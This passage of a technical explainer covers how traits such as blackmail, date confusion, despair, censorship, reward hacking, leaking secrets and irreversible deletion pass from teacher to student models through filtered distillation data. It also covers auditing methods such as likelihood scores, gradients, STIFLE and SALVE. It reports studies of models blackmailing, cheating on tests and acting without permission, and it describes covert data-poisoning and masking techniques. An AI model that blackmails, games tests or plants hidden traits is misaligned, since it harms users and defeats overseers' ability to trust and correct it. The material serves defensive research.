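To separate these, the team compared Gemini's training with Olmo's and swapped one part at a time. In the experiment described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash trained on the same Olmo prompts with different teachers' answers, so any difference between the resulting models must come from the answers.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Olmo's training set, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The result therefore does not depend on a quirk of Olmo's data, and neither the prompts nor pretraining can fully explain these two traits. A single Gemini character learned in pretraining is also unlikely, because the three traits did not vary together. Subliminal learning is unlikely too, because the models started from different weights. The remaining explanations are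 mild examples or a persona inferred from the answers.

Olmo itself may avoid blackmail only because it rarely notices the opportunity. That probably does not explain the result for Gemini 3 Flash. Flash trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity slightly less often than Flash trained on other teachers' answers, but it was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

Negative emotion depended less on the teacher. It fell when the team replaced Gemini's prompts with Olmo's, and it then changed little whichever model answered them. Gemini's prompts may leave the right behaviour unclear, or some may draw frustrated answers from the teacher, but the team did not investigate which. Pretraining seems to matter too, because an Olmo base model trained on Olmo's data scored significantly lower on negative emotion than the Gemini base model trained on the same data.

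### Deleting prompts and replacing answers

To find out which answers were responsible, the team guessed at several groups of prompts and trained new models with each group either deleted or answered by the other teacher. Two small groups stood out: 540 prompts on which the Gemini or Olmo answer involved role-play, and 734 on which either answer mentioned a date. The table below shows the results for blackmail and the role-play group. Its last column is a made-up calculation, explained after the table.

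| Role-play prompts | All other prompts | Blackmail | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Gemini's answers | Present | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present | 2 |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Olmo's answers | Olmo's answers | Absent | −3 + 0 = −3 |

Date confusion followed the same pattern for the prompts with dates. Replacing the answers to 5–7% of the prompts removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

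Deletion and replacement both take Gemini's answers out of the data, but a made-up calculation shows how their results can differ. Suppose the model blackmails whenever the total push towards blackmail exceeds 1. Gemini's role-play answers push by 3 and Olmo's by −3, while on all the other prompts Gemini's answers push by 2 and Olmo's by 0. Deleting the role-play prompts leaves a total of 2, so the model still blackmails. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's brings the total to −1, so it doesn't. A filter can't produce this second result because it only deletes answers and can't add examples of other behaviour.

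Google DeepMind similarly suggests that when filtering removes examples of a behaviour, the model generalises from related behaviour in the remaining data. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles. It thinks date confusion comes mainly from prompts that contain dates, but is consistent enough with Gemini's other answers to persist without those prompts.

Blackmail was also much easier to induce than date confusion. When the team mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, but blackmail seemed to need fewer of Gemini's answers. Almost every group the team tried affected blackmail. In one test, blackmail increased even though the team used Gemini's answers for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts. All 89 prompts came from a safety dataset, and at least one of the two models had refused each of them. A reviewer who read 300 random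 examples would have about a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the 89, but it would be an answer to a sensitive request, with no obvious connection to blackmail.

These results are preliminary, and the team found the groups partly by guessing. Role-play is not an obvious place to look for the source of blackmail, and a developer investigating a different trait would have to guess again.

### The same failure in open models

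An independent researcher repeated much of this with open-weight models, using teachers and students from different families to make subliminal learning unlikely. The first teacher, Gemma 3 27B, is a Google model prone to expressing despair. It answered 20,000 of Olmo's prompts, and a judge removed 1,011 examples for showing even the faintest negative emotion. A student built on Qwen3.5-9B-Base still scored 0.68 out of 10 for negative emotion. Removing every example flagged in any of several judge passes raised the number of deletions to 1,988 but lowered the score only to 0.63. A student taught by Llama 3.1 70B scored lower than both, so the teacher mattered more for this trait here than it had for Gemini.

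The experiment also tested whether Qwen had learned from the answers to identify as Gemma, and then behaved the way its pretraining data described Gemma. After the researcher removed all answers that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names, Qwen no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just as negative.

In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of the test. Training on its answers raised the blackmail rate in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26%. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with another model's lowered the rate to 8.7%, which closely matches the Gemini result. The trait did not pass to Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

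The censorship experiment was the clearest case of a filter having almost nothing to remove. Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts that are sensitive in China, answered the same 20,000 prompts, and a classifier flagged only four examples as China-sensitive. A Llama 3.2 3B student trained on the rest denied about 35% of the documented facts, compared with about 1% for the base model. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model lowered the rate to about 5%.

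That result seems to conflict with the study by Yu and colleagues, in which student models trained on a censoring teacher's financial reasoning did not become more censored. The models and subject matter differ. Olmo's prompts cover many subjects, and answers about politics in general may teach a way of handling awkward facts that a filter for Chinese topics would not catch.

A filter can also fail because the data did not teach the behaviour. Another group trained a low-cost version of Olmo 3 on 25,000 examples and ranked them by their apparent contribution to behaviours such as validating the user's feelings. Deleting the top 10% or 25% generally reduced the behaviours no more than deleting the same number at random. Many of the behaviours also appeared after training on coding problems alone. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned them earlier in training, and that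 almost any SFT data brings them out. The main exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce.

### Agent transcripts without the harmful steps

Filtering looks easier for agents, because a harmful action is a discrete step that a developer can find and delete. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested this with about 1,000 artificial transcripts per dataset. Each transcript listed an agent's tool calls and their results, with no written reasoning. For the harmful set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote some steps in which the agent caused harm, for example by shutting down another agent's process or using resources without permission. For the filtered set, the same model removed those steps. As controls, Dixit used transcripts written to be harmless from the start and ToolACE, a public dataset of tool calls.

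Llama 3.3 70B then trained on each set and took a test in which it could leak confidential information:

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful steps left in | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made no measurable difference. Training on the filtered transcripts still produced 9.1 points more leaking than training on transcripts Gemini had written as harmless, although neither set contained a harmful action. Dixit concludes that the instruction to write harmful behaviour affects the whole transcript. The tool names looked ordinary, so the difference may lie in which tools the agent calls and in what order, but Dixit did not test this.

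Training on transcripts that had been harmless from the start also produced more than half of the increase over the untrained model. The size of that increase depended on which model wrote the transcripts, so a developer who avoids harmful instructions has not removed the teacher's influence. The evidence is narrow, however, because Dixit used one student model and ran the leaking test 1,000 times on a single prompt. The small error margins therefore do not show how the rates would vary with other wording. Blackmail stayed below 3% with every dataset, and tests for scheming found none.

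Deliberately poisoned data has also survived a range of data-level defences, according to work by Draganov and colleagues (February 2026) that Dixit cites.

### When the filter shapes the data

In Dixit's study, the harmful steps were in the transcripts before the filter removed them. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* instead trained the students on plans for tasks that never called for a harmful action. The researchers first trained the teacher, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks that called for deletion. It then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as recording test results, and the students trained on the plans that passed the word list. The researchers tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the students could delete something or take a milder step.

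The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Their results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. Part of the increase did not come from the teacher's bias, because the rate was also higher, at 6.9%, in a matched control whose teacher had learned from the same 150 tasks with reversible actions in place of deletions. The team's revised paper reports smaller effects than the first version and withdraws one of its claims.

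In a second test, the agents could investigate before acting, and their commands were executed. The students irreversibly destroyed at least one resource in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the matched control and 6.4% for the untrained model. This is stronger evidence because the students could have investigated before deleting anything.

Adding the model judge did not help. It removed one plan out of 1,200, the one with the purge_records call, and the average rate after retraining was 41.8%. Removing that plan moved one student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%. This change is better evidence of the instability of small training runs than of the plan's effect, so one retrained student is not enough to judge a filter.

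The researchers also examined how filtering with the word list changed the data. The biased teacher often proposed a deletion where none made sense. For example, when asked to record the outcome of an incident review, it planned to delete the review file. The filter therefore rejected between 39% and 84% of its plans, depending on the training run, but less than 1% of the control teachers' plans. The biased teacher's remaining plans were also skewed towards certain prompts. In one run, they covered only 22 of the 60 original prompts, while the controls' plans covered all 60.

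A filter can therefore add a signal. If the teacher's bias determines which prompts survive, the set as a whole reflects the bias even when every remaining plan is harmless, and a judge that reads one plan at a time cannot detect this. Transfer also persisted in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data, so selection is not the only route. The researchers could not identify what carried the trait. The biased teacher's surviving plans used less consequential actions than the matched control's plans did, so simply imitating those actions should have made the students more cautious.

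### Correct answers to the wrong prompt

A filter can also check the right outcome and miss how the teacher reached it. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment on cheating at programming tasks. GPT-4o-mini received coding problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by writing code that treated that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a cheat. The experiment had four steps:

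1. The researchers added a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats with a model judge and by hand. That left 146 examples.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the prompt that encouraged cheating.
4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

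The trained model cheated significantly more than the original, although it had learned only from honest answers. A second model, trained on its own honest answers with the cheating prompt left in place, cheated less than before. The difference came from removing the prompt from the first model's training data, as developers commonly do when they use special instructions to generate data.

The likely explanation is visible in the teacher's reasoning, which was included in the training examples. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model noticed that a test expected the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20, considered a workaround, and then wrote a correct function. The filter rightly passed the code, but training on the example also reinforced the thought of cheating.

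To see whether subliminal learning was also involved, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often before the training. But in every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. The effect therefore does not depend entirely on a shared base model, though it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where a hidden signal may have added to it. Nobody trained a student on the code alone to measure how much the reasoning contributed. The researchers do not think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

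### Where filtering works

Filtering works well when a trait comes from a distinct set of examples that a judge can recognise. The group that failed to filter out Olmo's general habits also tested this case by mixing 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice into 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A model judge picked out 5,837 of the 6,000 bad examples, and removing them cut the rate to zero. Removing the same number of examples at random only cut it to 13.9%. The judge's prompt was almost the same as the one that had failed on the general habits, so the difference in results came from the data.

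Filtering can also keep knowledge out of a model. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* removed text about biological risks from a model's pretraining data. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of expert-selected papers on the subject, the model had noticeably less knowledge of it than a model trained on unfiltered text. Hazardous facts appear in particular documents, and a model trained without those documents has little from which to infer the facts. A disposition such as caution or flattery can affect every answer a teacher model writes, so it is much harder to remove by deleting some of the answers.

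A model may still pick up a visible trait from text that shows it, and filtering is the easiest way to remove that text. OpenAI used a filter as part of its repair for the goblins. Known bad examples are worth removing even though others might be hidden. But once a filter has removed the obvious cases, making it stricter may achieve little. The second round of deletions had little effect on Gemma's despair.

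### What a passed filter supports

A developer can state what the filter looked for, how reliably the filter finds it, and how much is probably left. In the invented customer-service example, the company removed 2,000 rude or unsafe answers from Part A and kept 40,000. Suppose it had mixed 100 known bad answers into the data before filtering, and the filter had caught 94. If the filter catches real bad answers equally often, the 2,000 were 94% of about 2,128, so about 128 remain. The true number is probably higher, because people tend to plant blatant examples and real ones can be mild.

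The company could then truthfully write: "We removed answers that our judge marked as rude or unsafe. The judge caught 94 of 100 planted examples, and we estimate that at least 100 such answers remain among 40,000." It should save the judge's version, prompt and threshold with the lineage record. It should also keep the teacher's system prompt there, partly because honest answers written under a bad prompt in the cheating experiment were not equivalent to those written under a neutral one.

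The record should also include the share of examples the filter rejected and the share it rejects from a matched control. A large gap suggests that the teacher is biased. If a filter rejects 84% of one teacher's plans and almost none of another's, the remaining 16% still come from a strongly biased model, and the developer has more reason to replace that teacher than to trust those plans. A small gap is much weaker evidence about the teacher, because the trait still passed in the larger agent models, where the filter kept most of the data.

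None of this is evidence that the student will not be rude, and a filter for rudeness provides no evidence about flattery or censorship. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that a developer who suspects a teacher often does not know which trait to look for. It therefore proposes searching for a common direction in the weight changes that a teacher's datasets cause, instead of searching the text.

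## Auditing a dataset with a model's internals

An auditor can run a model on a training example and use the model's probabilities, activations or gradients to estimate the effect of training on it. Unlike a content filter, which judges an example by its meaning, such an audit can detect a trait in text that looks harmless to every reader. But its result holds only for the model the auditor used, and several of these audits can find only traits the auditor already suspects.

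### A likelihood score

The simplest audit compares two probabilities. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, the auditor calculates

s(x, y) = (1/T) [log p(y | trait prompt, x) − log p(y | neutral prompt, x)]

where p is the probability that the student's base model gives to the whole response. The trait prompt is a system prompt that names the suspected trait, and the neutral prompt leaves it out. A positive score means that the trait prompt makes the response more probable.

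The judge in Magistrali and colleagues' experiment ranked continuations by this score, without dividing by length. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes Logit-Linear Selection, a version for preference data that subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred response's. Both methods use the score to choose data, so they don't show how often an audit using it would find or miss a trait.

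An invented example shows why the auditor should look at the average. The company from the customer-service example suspects that its in-house model support-2 flatters people, and scores 10,000 of the answers in Part A under a prompt about flattery. The mean score is 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.05. No single answer stands out, because the shift is only a twenty-fifth of the ordinary spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 51.6% of them are positive, where an unshifted set would have 50%. But the standard error of the mean is

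0.05 / √10,000 = 0.0005

so the mean lies 4 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a result that extreme about once in 16,000 tests.

If the company suspected only flattery, that is strong evidence of a shift. If the company tried 1,000 candidate traits and flattery scored highest, the evidence is weaker, because a high score is more likely to occur by chance among 1,000 tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.06, just above this result. The company can still score all 40,000 answers. If the mean and spread stay the same, the standard error falls to 0.00025 and the mean lies 8 standard errors from zero.

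Even then, zero is the wrong baseline. The average score is below zero when the neutral-prompted model writes the answers, because each model on average gives its own text a higher probability than another model does. For the same reason, the average is above zero when the prompted model writes them, by a similar amount if the two distributions are close. A real teacher matches neither model. The system prompt of support-2 specifies "warm and brief" answers, and a prompt about flattery probably also makes warm answers more probable, so the score could be positive without any flattery.

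A matched control deals with this. The company has the untouched base model answer the same questions under the same "warm and brief" prompt, applies the same filters, and scores the results. With 10,000 control answers and the same spread, the standard error of the difference between the two means is about 0.0007. If the control's mean is 0.0015, the difference is 0.0005, which is less than one standard error, and the apparent flattery was mostly warmth. A control can also strengthen the finding. If its mean is −0.002, the difference is 0.004, or 5.7 standard errors, which passes even the stricter threshold.

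The signal in laboratory data is much larger than in this example. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that number lists from animal-loving Qwen2.5-7B teachers have an average loss of 0.516 under Qwen's default prompt and 0.410 under the teacher's actual prompt. If that loss is an average per token, as is usual, the mean score would be about 0.106, some 50 times the invented figure. However, an auditor rarely knows the teacher's exact prompt, and a teacher that acquired its trait through fine-tuning has no such prompt.

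### Activations and gradients

An auditor can also look for the trait in the model's activations. Chen and colleagues proposed an early audit of this kind in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They obtained a vector for a trait such as sycophancy by averaging a model's activations over responses that show the trait and subtracting the average over responses that don't. To audit a dataset, they calculated

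[mean activation on the dataset's responses − mean activation on the model's own responses] · v / ‖v‖

where v is the persona vector and both sets of responses answer the same prompts. A large positive value predicts that fine-tuning will strengthen the trait. The method needs a guess at the trait, and it works only if the model's activations move towards the trait as it reads the text.

That second condition seems to fail for number lists. Hadley and Gultepe ran the untouched base model on 512 lists from a teacher with a steering vector added and 512 from an unbiased teacher. They compared the difference between the two sets' mean activations with the steering vectors for a range of animals, which is close to the persona-vector calculation. The difference did not point towards the teacher's animal in Gemma 2B or Llama 3.1 8B, and adding it to the model as a steering vector produced no coherent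 preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* cites work by Wang and colleagues (2026) that searches for subliminal signals in a dataset's average representations, so the question may still be open.

Gradients worked better. For each list, Hadley and Gultepe calculated how the loss would change with a small change in the activations, then averaged these gradients over the dataset. In Gemma, the average gradient for each steered dataset clearly matched the vector for that dataset's animal, and steering with it moderately affected the model's stated preference. In Llama, the match was weaker and steering with the gradient had no coherent effect.

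The contrast makes sense. Activations depend on the text the model has read so far, and one list of numbers reads much like another. The loss gradient also depends on how the next token differs from what the model expected, and that is where a teacher's quirks appear. Suppose the teacher's only difference from the base model is a small vector v added to the activations h. Averaged over text that the teacher samples, the gradient is then approximately

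−Fv

where F, called the Fisher information, is a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in h. As in the earlier argument about weights, moving against this gradient cannot lead away from v. But F also stretches and rotates v, so the match can be poor even when the signal is real.

With prompted teachers, the gradients revealed nothing useful in either model, which fits the pair's view that a single vector usually cannot reproduce a prompt's effect. Blank and colleagues did find a weak signal in such gradients, perhaps because they took their reference vector from the trait prompt. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* argues more generally that whether an audit can work depends on where in the network the signal travels, and reports a negative result for behaviour carried by the body of the network.

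Hadley and Gultepe could not identify the animal from even the successful gradients alone. When they checked which tokens each gradient would make more probable, no animal words appeared near the top of the list. They could recognise a match only because they already had the correct vectors for comparison, and they point out that an auditor would not have these.

Their other experiment comes closer to a usable audit. They trained a single steering vector on each dataset, as described earlier, and checked which tokens it promoted, so they didn't need to guess the trait. For steered teachers, the top tokens included "Cats", "dragon" and "owl", but for prompted teachers, the vectors promoted unrelated words and fragments.

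### Finding the responsible examples

An auditor can also use gradients to rank individual examples. In data attribution, the auditor picks questions that reveal a trait, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and estimates how much training on each example would change the answers. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested such rankings by training one student on the highest-ranked tenth of the data and another on the lowest-ranked tenth. If the ranking is right, the first student should show much more of the trait.

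When the researchers ranked whole examples, the gap between the two students varied widely by model. It was substantial for Qwen2.5-3B and small for Llama-3.2-1B. For OLMo-3-7B, it was too small to distinguish from noise for every animal except dogs.

Ranking single tokens worked better. The best gradient method, EK-FAC, corrects each gradient for the curvature of the loss. Its gap ranged from 0.25 to 1.30, where 1 is the difference between the base model and a student trained on all the data. Divergence tokens gave an even stronger signal.

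However, EK-FAC's scores sometimes had the wrong sign. In some settings, tokens in the middle of the ranking had no effect, while tokens scored as opposing the trait taught it about as well as tokens scored as favouring it. In those settings, a developer who removed only the high-scoring tokens would leave much of the trait in place.

### Comparing biased answers with clean ones

An auditor who has a clean version of the dataset can search for what distinguishes it from the suspect version. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this in *GhostBusters* (2026), using data from Draganov and colleagues' data-poisoning study, *Phantom Transfer*. Their method, GradDiff, identifies the poisoned trait without the auditor having to specify it in advance.

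These details are second-hand, from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical summary signed by a language model. It describes teacher models that favoured Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and 4,000 poisoned responses, each paired with a clean one. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student. GradDiff returned the themes of US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. The themes from a rival method, ActDiff, were less clearly related to the targets. The names suggest that GradDiff compares gradients and ActDiff compares activations. If so, the result agrees with what Hadley and Gultepe found.

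These themes are only hints. An auditor would have to work out that British spelling indicates affection for the United Kingdom, when it might only indicate a British teacher. Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate. According to Barlark, the researchers call *Phantom Transfer* an unrealistically favourable test and note that their methods were slow and took a lot of computation. Having a clean twin for every response is also unrealistic, because a developer who could produce these twins could usually train on them instead.

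In Barlark, the researchers also tried to remove a trait they already knew about. Replacing the 1% of poisoned responses that a new attribution method ranked highest cut the rate at which the student mentioned the target from 63% to 31%. Replacing 1% chosen by an LLM judge cut it to 54%, and replacing a random 1% cut it to 61%. If these figures are right, attribution found influential responses that the judge missed when reading the text. Replacing responses generally worked better than deleting them, as it had in Google DeepMind's work on blackmail and date confusion, although some of the benefit came just from adding clean data.

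### What one teacher's datasets have in common

An auditor without a clean dataset may have several datasets on different subjects from the same teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* uses these to search for a trait that nobody has specified in advance. Its method, STIFLE, assumes that the teacher's trait changes a model's weights in much the same way whichever dataset the model is trained on, while the skills taught vary between datasets.

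The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the base model on each of m datasets and records the change in weights, Δ₁ to Δₘ. Let Δ̄ be the average change and S the matrix of variances and covariances between the changes. The estimated trait direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks directions in which the datasets disagree. An invented example with four datasets and only two directions, one for the trait and one for a skill, shows the effect:

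| Dataset | Change along the trait | Change along the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Mean | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Mean divided by variance | 100 | 1 |

The average change points mostly toward the skill, but dividing it by the variance gives a direction that points almost entirely toward the trait. The calculation is this simple only because the two columns are uncorrelated. The method assumes that real traits and skills are uncorrelated too. The paper defines a direction's inconsistency as its variance divided by its squared mean, which here is 0.01 for the trait and 0.25 for the skill. It proves that the share of û's squared length that points away from the trait is at most the square of the ratio of the trait's inconsistency to the skill's, plus an error term that is small if the assumptions nearly hold. In the example,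 the bound is 0.0016.

The researchers tested STIFLE on ten tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B teachers that had a preference for a particular animal. The tasks included numbers, code, mathematical reasoning, common-sense questions, news summaries, and lists of names, colours, minerals, chemical elements and musical instruments. They used rules and a GPT-4.1 judge to remove references to the animal. All ten tasks could transmit a preference, but unevenly. For example, news summaries transmitted a preference for whales at close to 100% but did not transmit one for giraffes.

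For each test, the researchers estimated û from nine tasks and applied it to a student trained on the tenth. Subtracting the student's component along û removed the preference without harming its task performance, which is good evidence that the direction carried the trait.

An auditor who doesn't know the trait has to find out what û means. The researchers did this by changing a student's weights to

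base weights + Δ − α(Δ · û)û

Setting α to 1 removes the component along û. With α between about 5 and 8, the student mentioned its teacher's animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as the capital of France, so a reader could identify the trait without guessing it beforehand. Higher values produced gibberish. The paper describes large values as amplifying the trait, but by this formula an α of 6 leaves a component five times the original size with the opposite sign. It is unclear why reversing a preference for owls should make a model talk about owls, and the explanation matters for using this method to identify unfamiliar traits.

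STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so the paper presents it as a screening tool. The main experiments all used teachers with a trait, so they do not measure how often a teacher without one would produce a false alarm. A developer could measure this by running the method on datasets from the unmodified base model. The experiments also covered only animal preferences, one model and rank-8 LoRA.

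The researchers argue that a trait passing through only some datasets is mostly harmless, because the student will not show it reliably. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer who trains a student on news summaries alone could still give it a strong love of whales, even if the teacher's other data transmits that trait weakly. Conditional traits, such as answering in French when a prompt contains a female name, are another possible gap, which the researchers leave to future work.

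### Recovering the trait as a prompt

The likelihood score tests prompts that an auditor has thought of. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* instead searches for the prompt that best explains the data. Suppose the base model wrote the responses under an unknown system prompt s\*. For any other prompt s, the average loss on the responses is

L(s) = H + KL(s\*, s)

H is the entropy of the teacher's responses and does not depend on s. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's output probabilities under s differ from those under s\*. It is never negative and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so no prompt can have a lower average loss than the teacher's own. This search is the likelihood audit without a list of guessed prompts, because the prompt with the lowest loss also has the highest average score per token against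 any fixed neutral prompt.

Nobody can try every possible prompt. The paper's method, SALVE, searches in three steps:

1. It trains a soft prompt, which is a sequence of 128 vectors that takes the place of the system prompt, to minimise the loss on the dataset. The model's own weights stay frozen.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model put the soft prompt into words.
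3. It builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 continuations for each of four drafts, measures their loss on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four drafts.

The third step is necessary because the model often answers with a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant". It also takes the most compute, because up to 768 drafts must each be scored on 256 examples.

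The researchers compared SALVE with other prompt-search methods, using number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls. They ran each method five times per animal. The table includes three of the other methods. OPRO uses another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to propose prompts based on examples and earlier scores. GBDA uses gradients to search over tokens. LARGO, on which SALVE builds, also puts a soft prompt into words but does not search sentence by sentence.

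| Prompt | Loss on the lists | Answers naming the animal under this prompt | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% | – |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | 5% | – |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |

OPRO's failure fits the other evidence that nobody can find the animal by reading the lists. GBDA's gibberish prompts predicted the numbers almost as well as SALVE's did, yet hardly changed the model's favourite animal. A prompt can therefore get a good likelihood score without describing the trait, so an auditor should also check how the model behaves when given the prompt.

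SALVE recovered the animal even from lists that did not change a student's preference, including lists for the Llama 3 models that acquired the preference only when the training was altered. A positive result therefore means that the data contains the trait, but a student trained on it may not learn it. This is useful to a developer who has not yet chosen a training method.

The researchers also mixed the biased lists with random numbers or with lists from an unbiased teacher. As the share of biased lists grew, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same point that the student's preference for it began to rise.

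The prompt search was much less reliable when the teachers had a steering vector added instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a draft that named the animal but selected a more generic one that fitted the data better. A single prompt may be too crude a description of what the vector did. Training a single steering vector on the data identified the animal for steered teachers but failed for prompted ones. An auditor who doesn't know how a teacher acquired its traits therefore has a reason to use both methods.

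The most realistic test used ordinary preference data. The researchers took about 740,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset and used Logit-Linear Selection to pick the 25,000 that best agreed with a prompt asking for sycophancy. They made a second selection with a prompt asking for malice. Training on either selection strengthened the corresponding trait in all five student models tested, four of which were unrelated to the model used for selection. SALVE then used each student to search for a prompt, and a language model read that prompt and made five guesses about what the training would change.

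For almost every student, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which the reader could usually guess the trait. On a random selection of pairs, the guesses were almost always wrong, so false alarms were rare. But success varied between runs. One recovered prompt began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI", while one from the sycophancy data contained only a film recommendation. Another described sycophancy well but also described the model as very judgmental about carbohydrates, a trait nobody had introduced.

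An auditor could guard against such inventions by using SALVE to find a prompt with one half of the data, then calculating that prompt's likelihood score on the other half and on a matched control. Because this tests one prompt instead of 1,000, the ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors applies. The researchers measured loss on held-out examples but did not test this combination as an audit. They also used only datasets constructed to carry a trait, and they expect messier data to be harder.

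### What the auditor needs

All these methods need a model's weights, and the best choice is the student's base model. An audit with that model measures what the data could do to this student, regardless of who wrote the data. The dataset needs a new audit if another team wants to use it to train a student with a different base model.

| Method | Access to the teacher | Clean data | Guess at the trait | Main weakness |
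|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | No | Matched control | Yes | Unknown error rate as an audit |
| Persona-vector projection | No | The model's own answers | Yes | Text may not activate the trait |
| Average gradient | No | Control helps | Yes, as a vector | Mostly fails for prompted teachers |
| Data attribution | No | No | Yes, as test questions | Varies by model; sign can be wrong |
| Trained steering vector | No | No | No | Fails for prompted teachers |
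| GradDiff | No | A clean twin for each response | No | Returns themes that need interpretation |
| STIFLE | Several varied datasets from it | No | No | Always returns a direction |
| SALVE | No | Control helps | No | Less reliable for steered teachers |

In the customer-service example, the company is best placed to audit Part A because it has the weights of the student's base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and could run SALVE without guessing a trait. It could also have support-2 write datasets on other subjects for STIFLE. For Part C, it has only transcripts from a closed model. It can still run SALVE on them with the student's base model, and a trait that can't be detected with that model is less likely to reach the student through a hidden signal. But none of the experiments above used agent transcripts, so failing to detect a trait in Part C would be only weak evidence that none is present.

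### Traits without a biased teacher

A dataset is worth auditing even when the lineage record shows that every teacher was unbiased. For example, a model could learn flattery from the preference data above even if no teacher was prone to it, because the trait came from the choice of pairs.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They took 19,990 requests to continue a list of numbers and used a program to fill in the replies with random numbers from 0 to 999. After training a Llama-3.2-1B student on the full dataset, they used gradients to estimate how much each number pushed the student towards a chosen animal. They then trained a fresh student on the same lists but left some numbers out of the loss.

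Leaving out the 27% of numbers that most disfavoured elephants raised the share of answers naming an elephant from 17% to 80%. For cats, the share rose from 2% to 54%. Leaving out the numbers that most favoured an animal reduced its share to about zero, and leaving out numbers at random changed little. The effect did not depend on a few numbers. Leaving out only 10% raised the elephant's share to 50%, and leaving out a tenth from the middle of the ranking had an intermediate effect. The effect was weak for some animals, such as snakes and dragons, and nearly absent for polar bears.

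Long and Paulo describe their note as preliminary and are unsure why the method works. It worked best in models that treat a multi-digit number as one token, and the most effective numbers differed between models and even between training runs with different random seeds. Someone has to calculate the right numbers for a particular student, so this is unlikely to happen by accident.

A lineage record that lists only what generated the text would show only a random-number generator. Inspecting the text wouldn't reveal the trait either, because the file still contains the complete lists and the trait comes from which numbers count towards the loss. A record therefore has to include every selection and masking step, along with any model whose scores guided it. An audit has to cover the tokens that the student will actually train on.

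An audit also has to cover the final training mixture. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with a system prompt that openly told it to care only about passing the grading script. The trained model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as the untrained model. When they mixed the cheating examples with clean ones that had a normal prompt, so that only 20% of the data showed cheating, the rate rose to 16% when the cheating prompt was present but did not change under the normal prompt.

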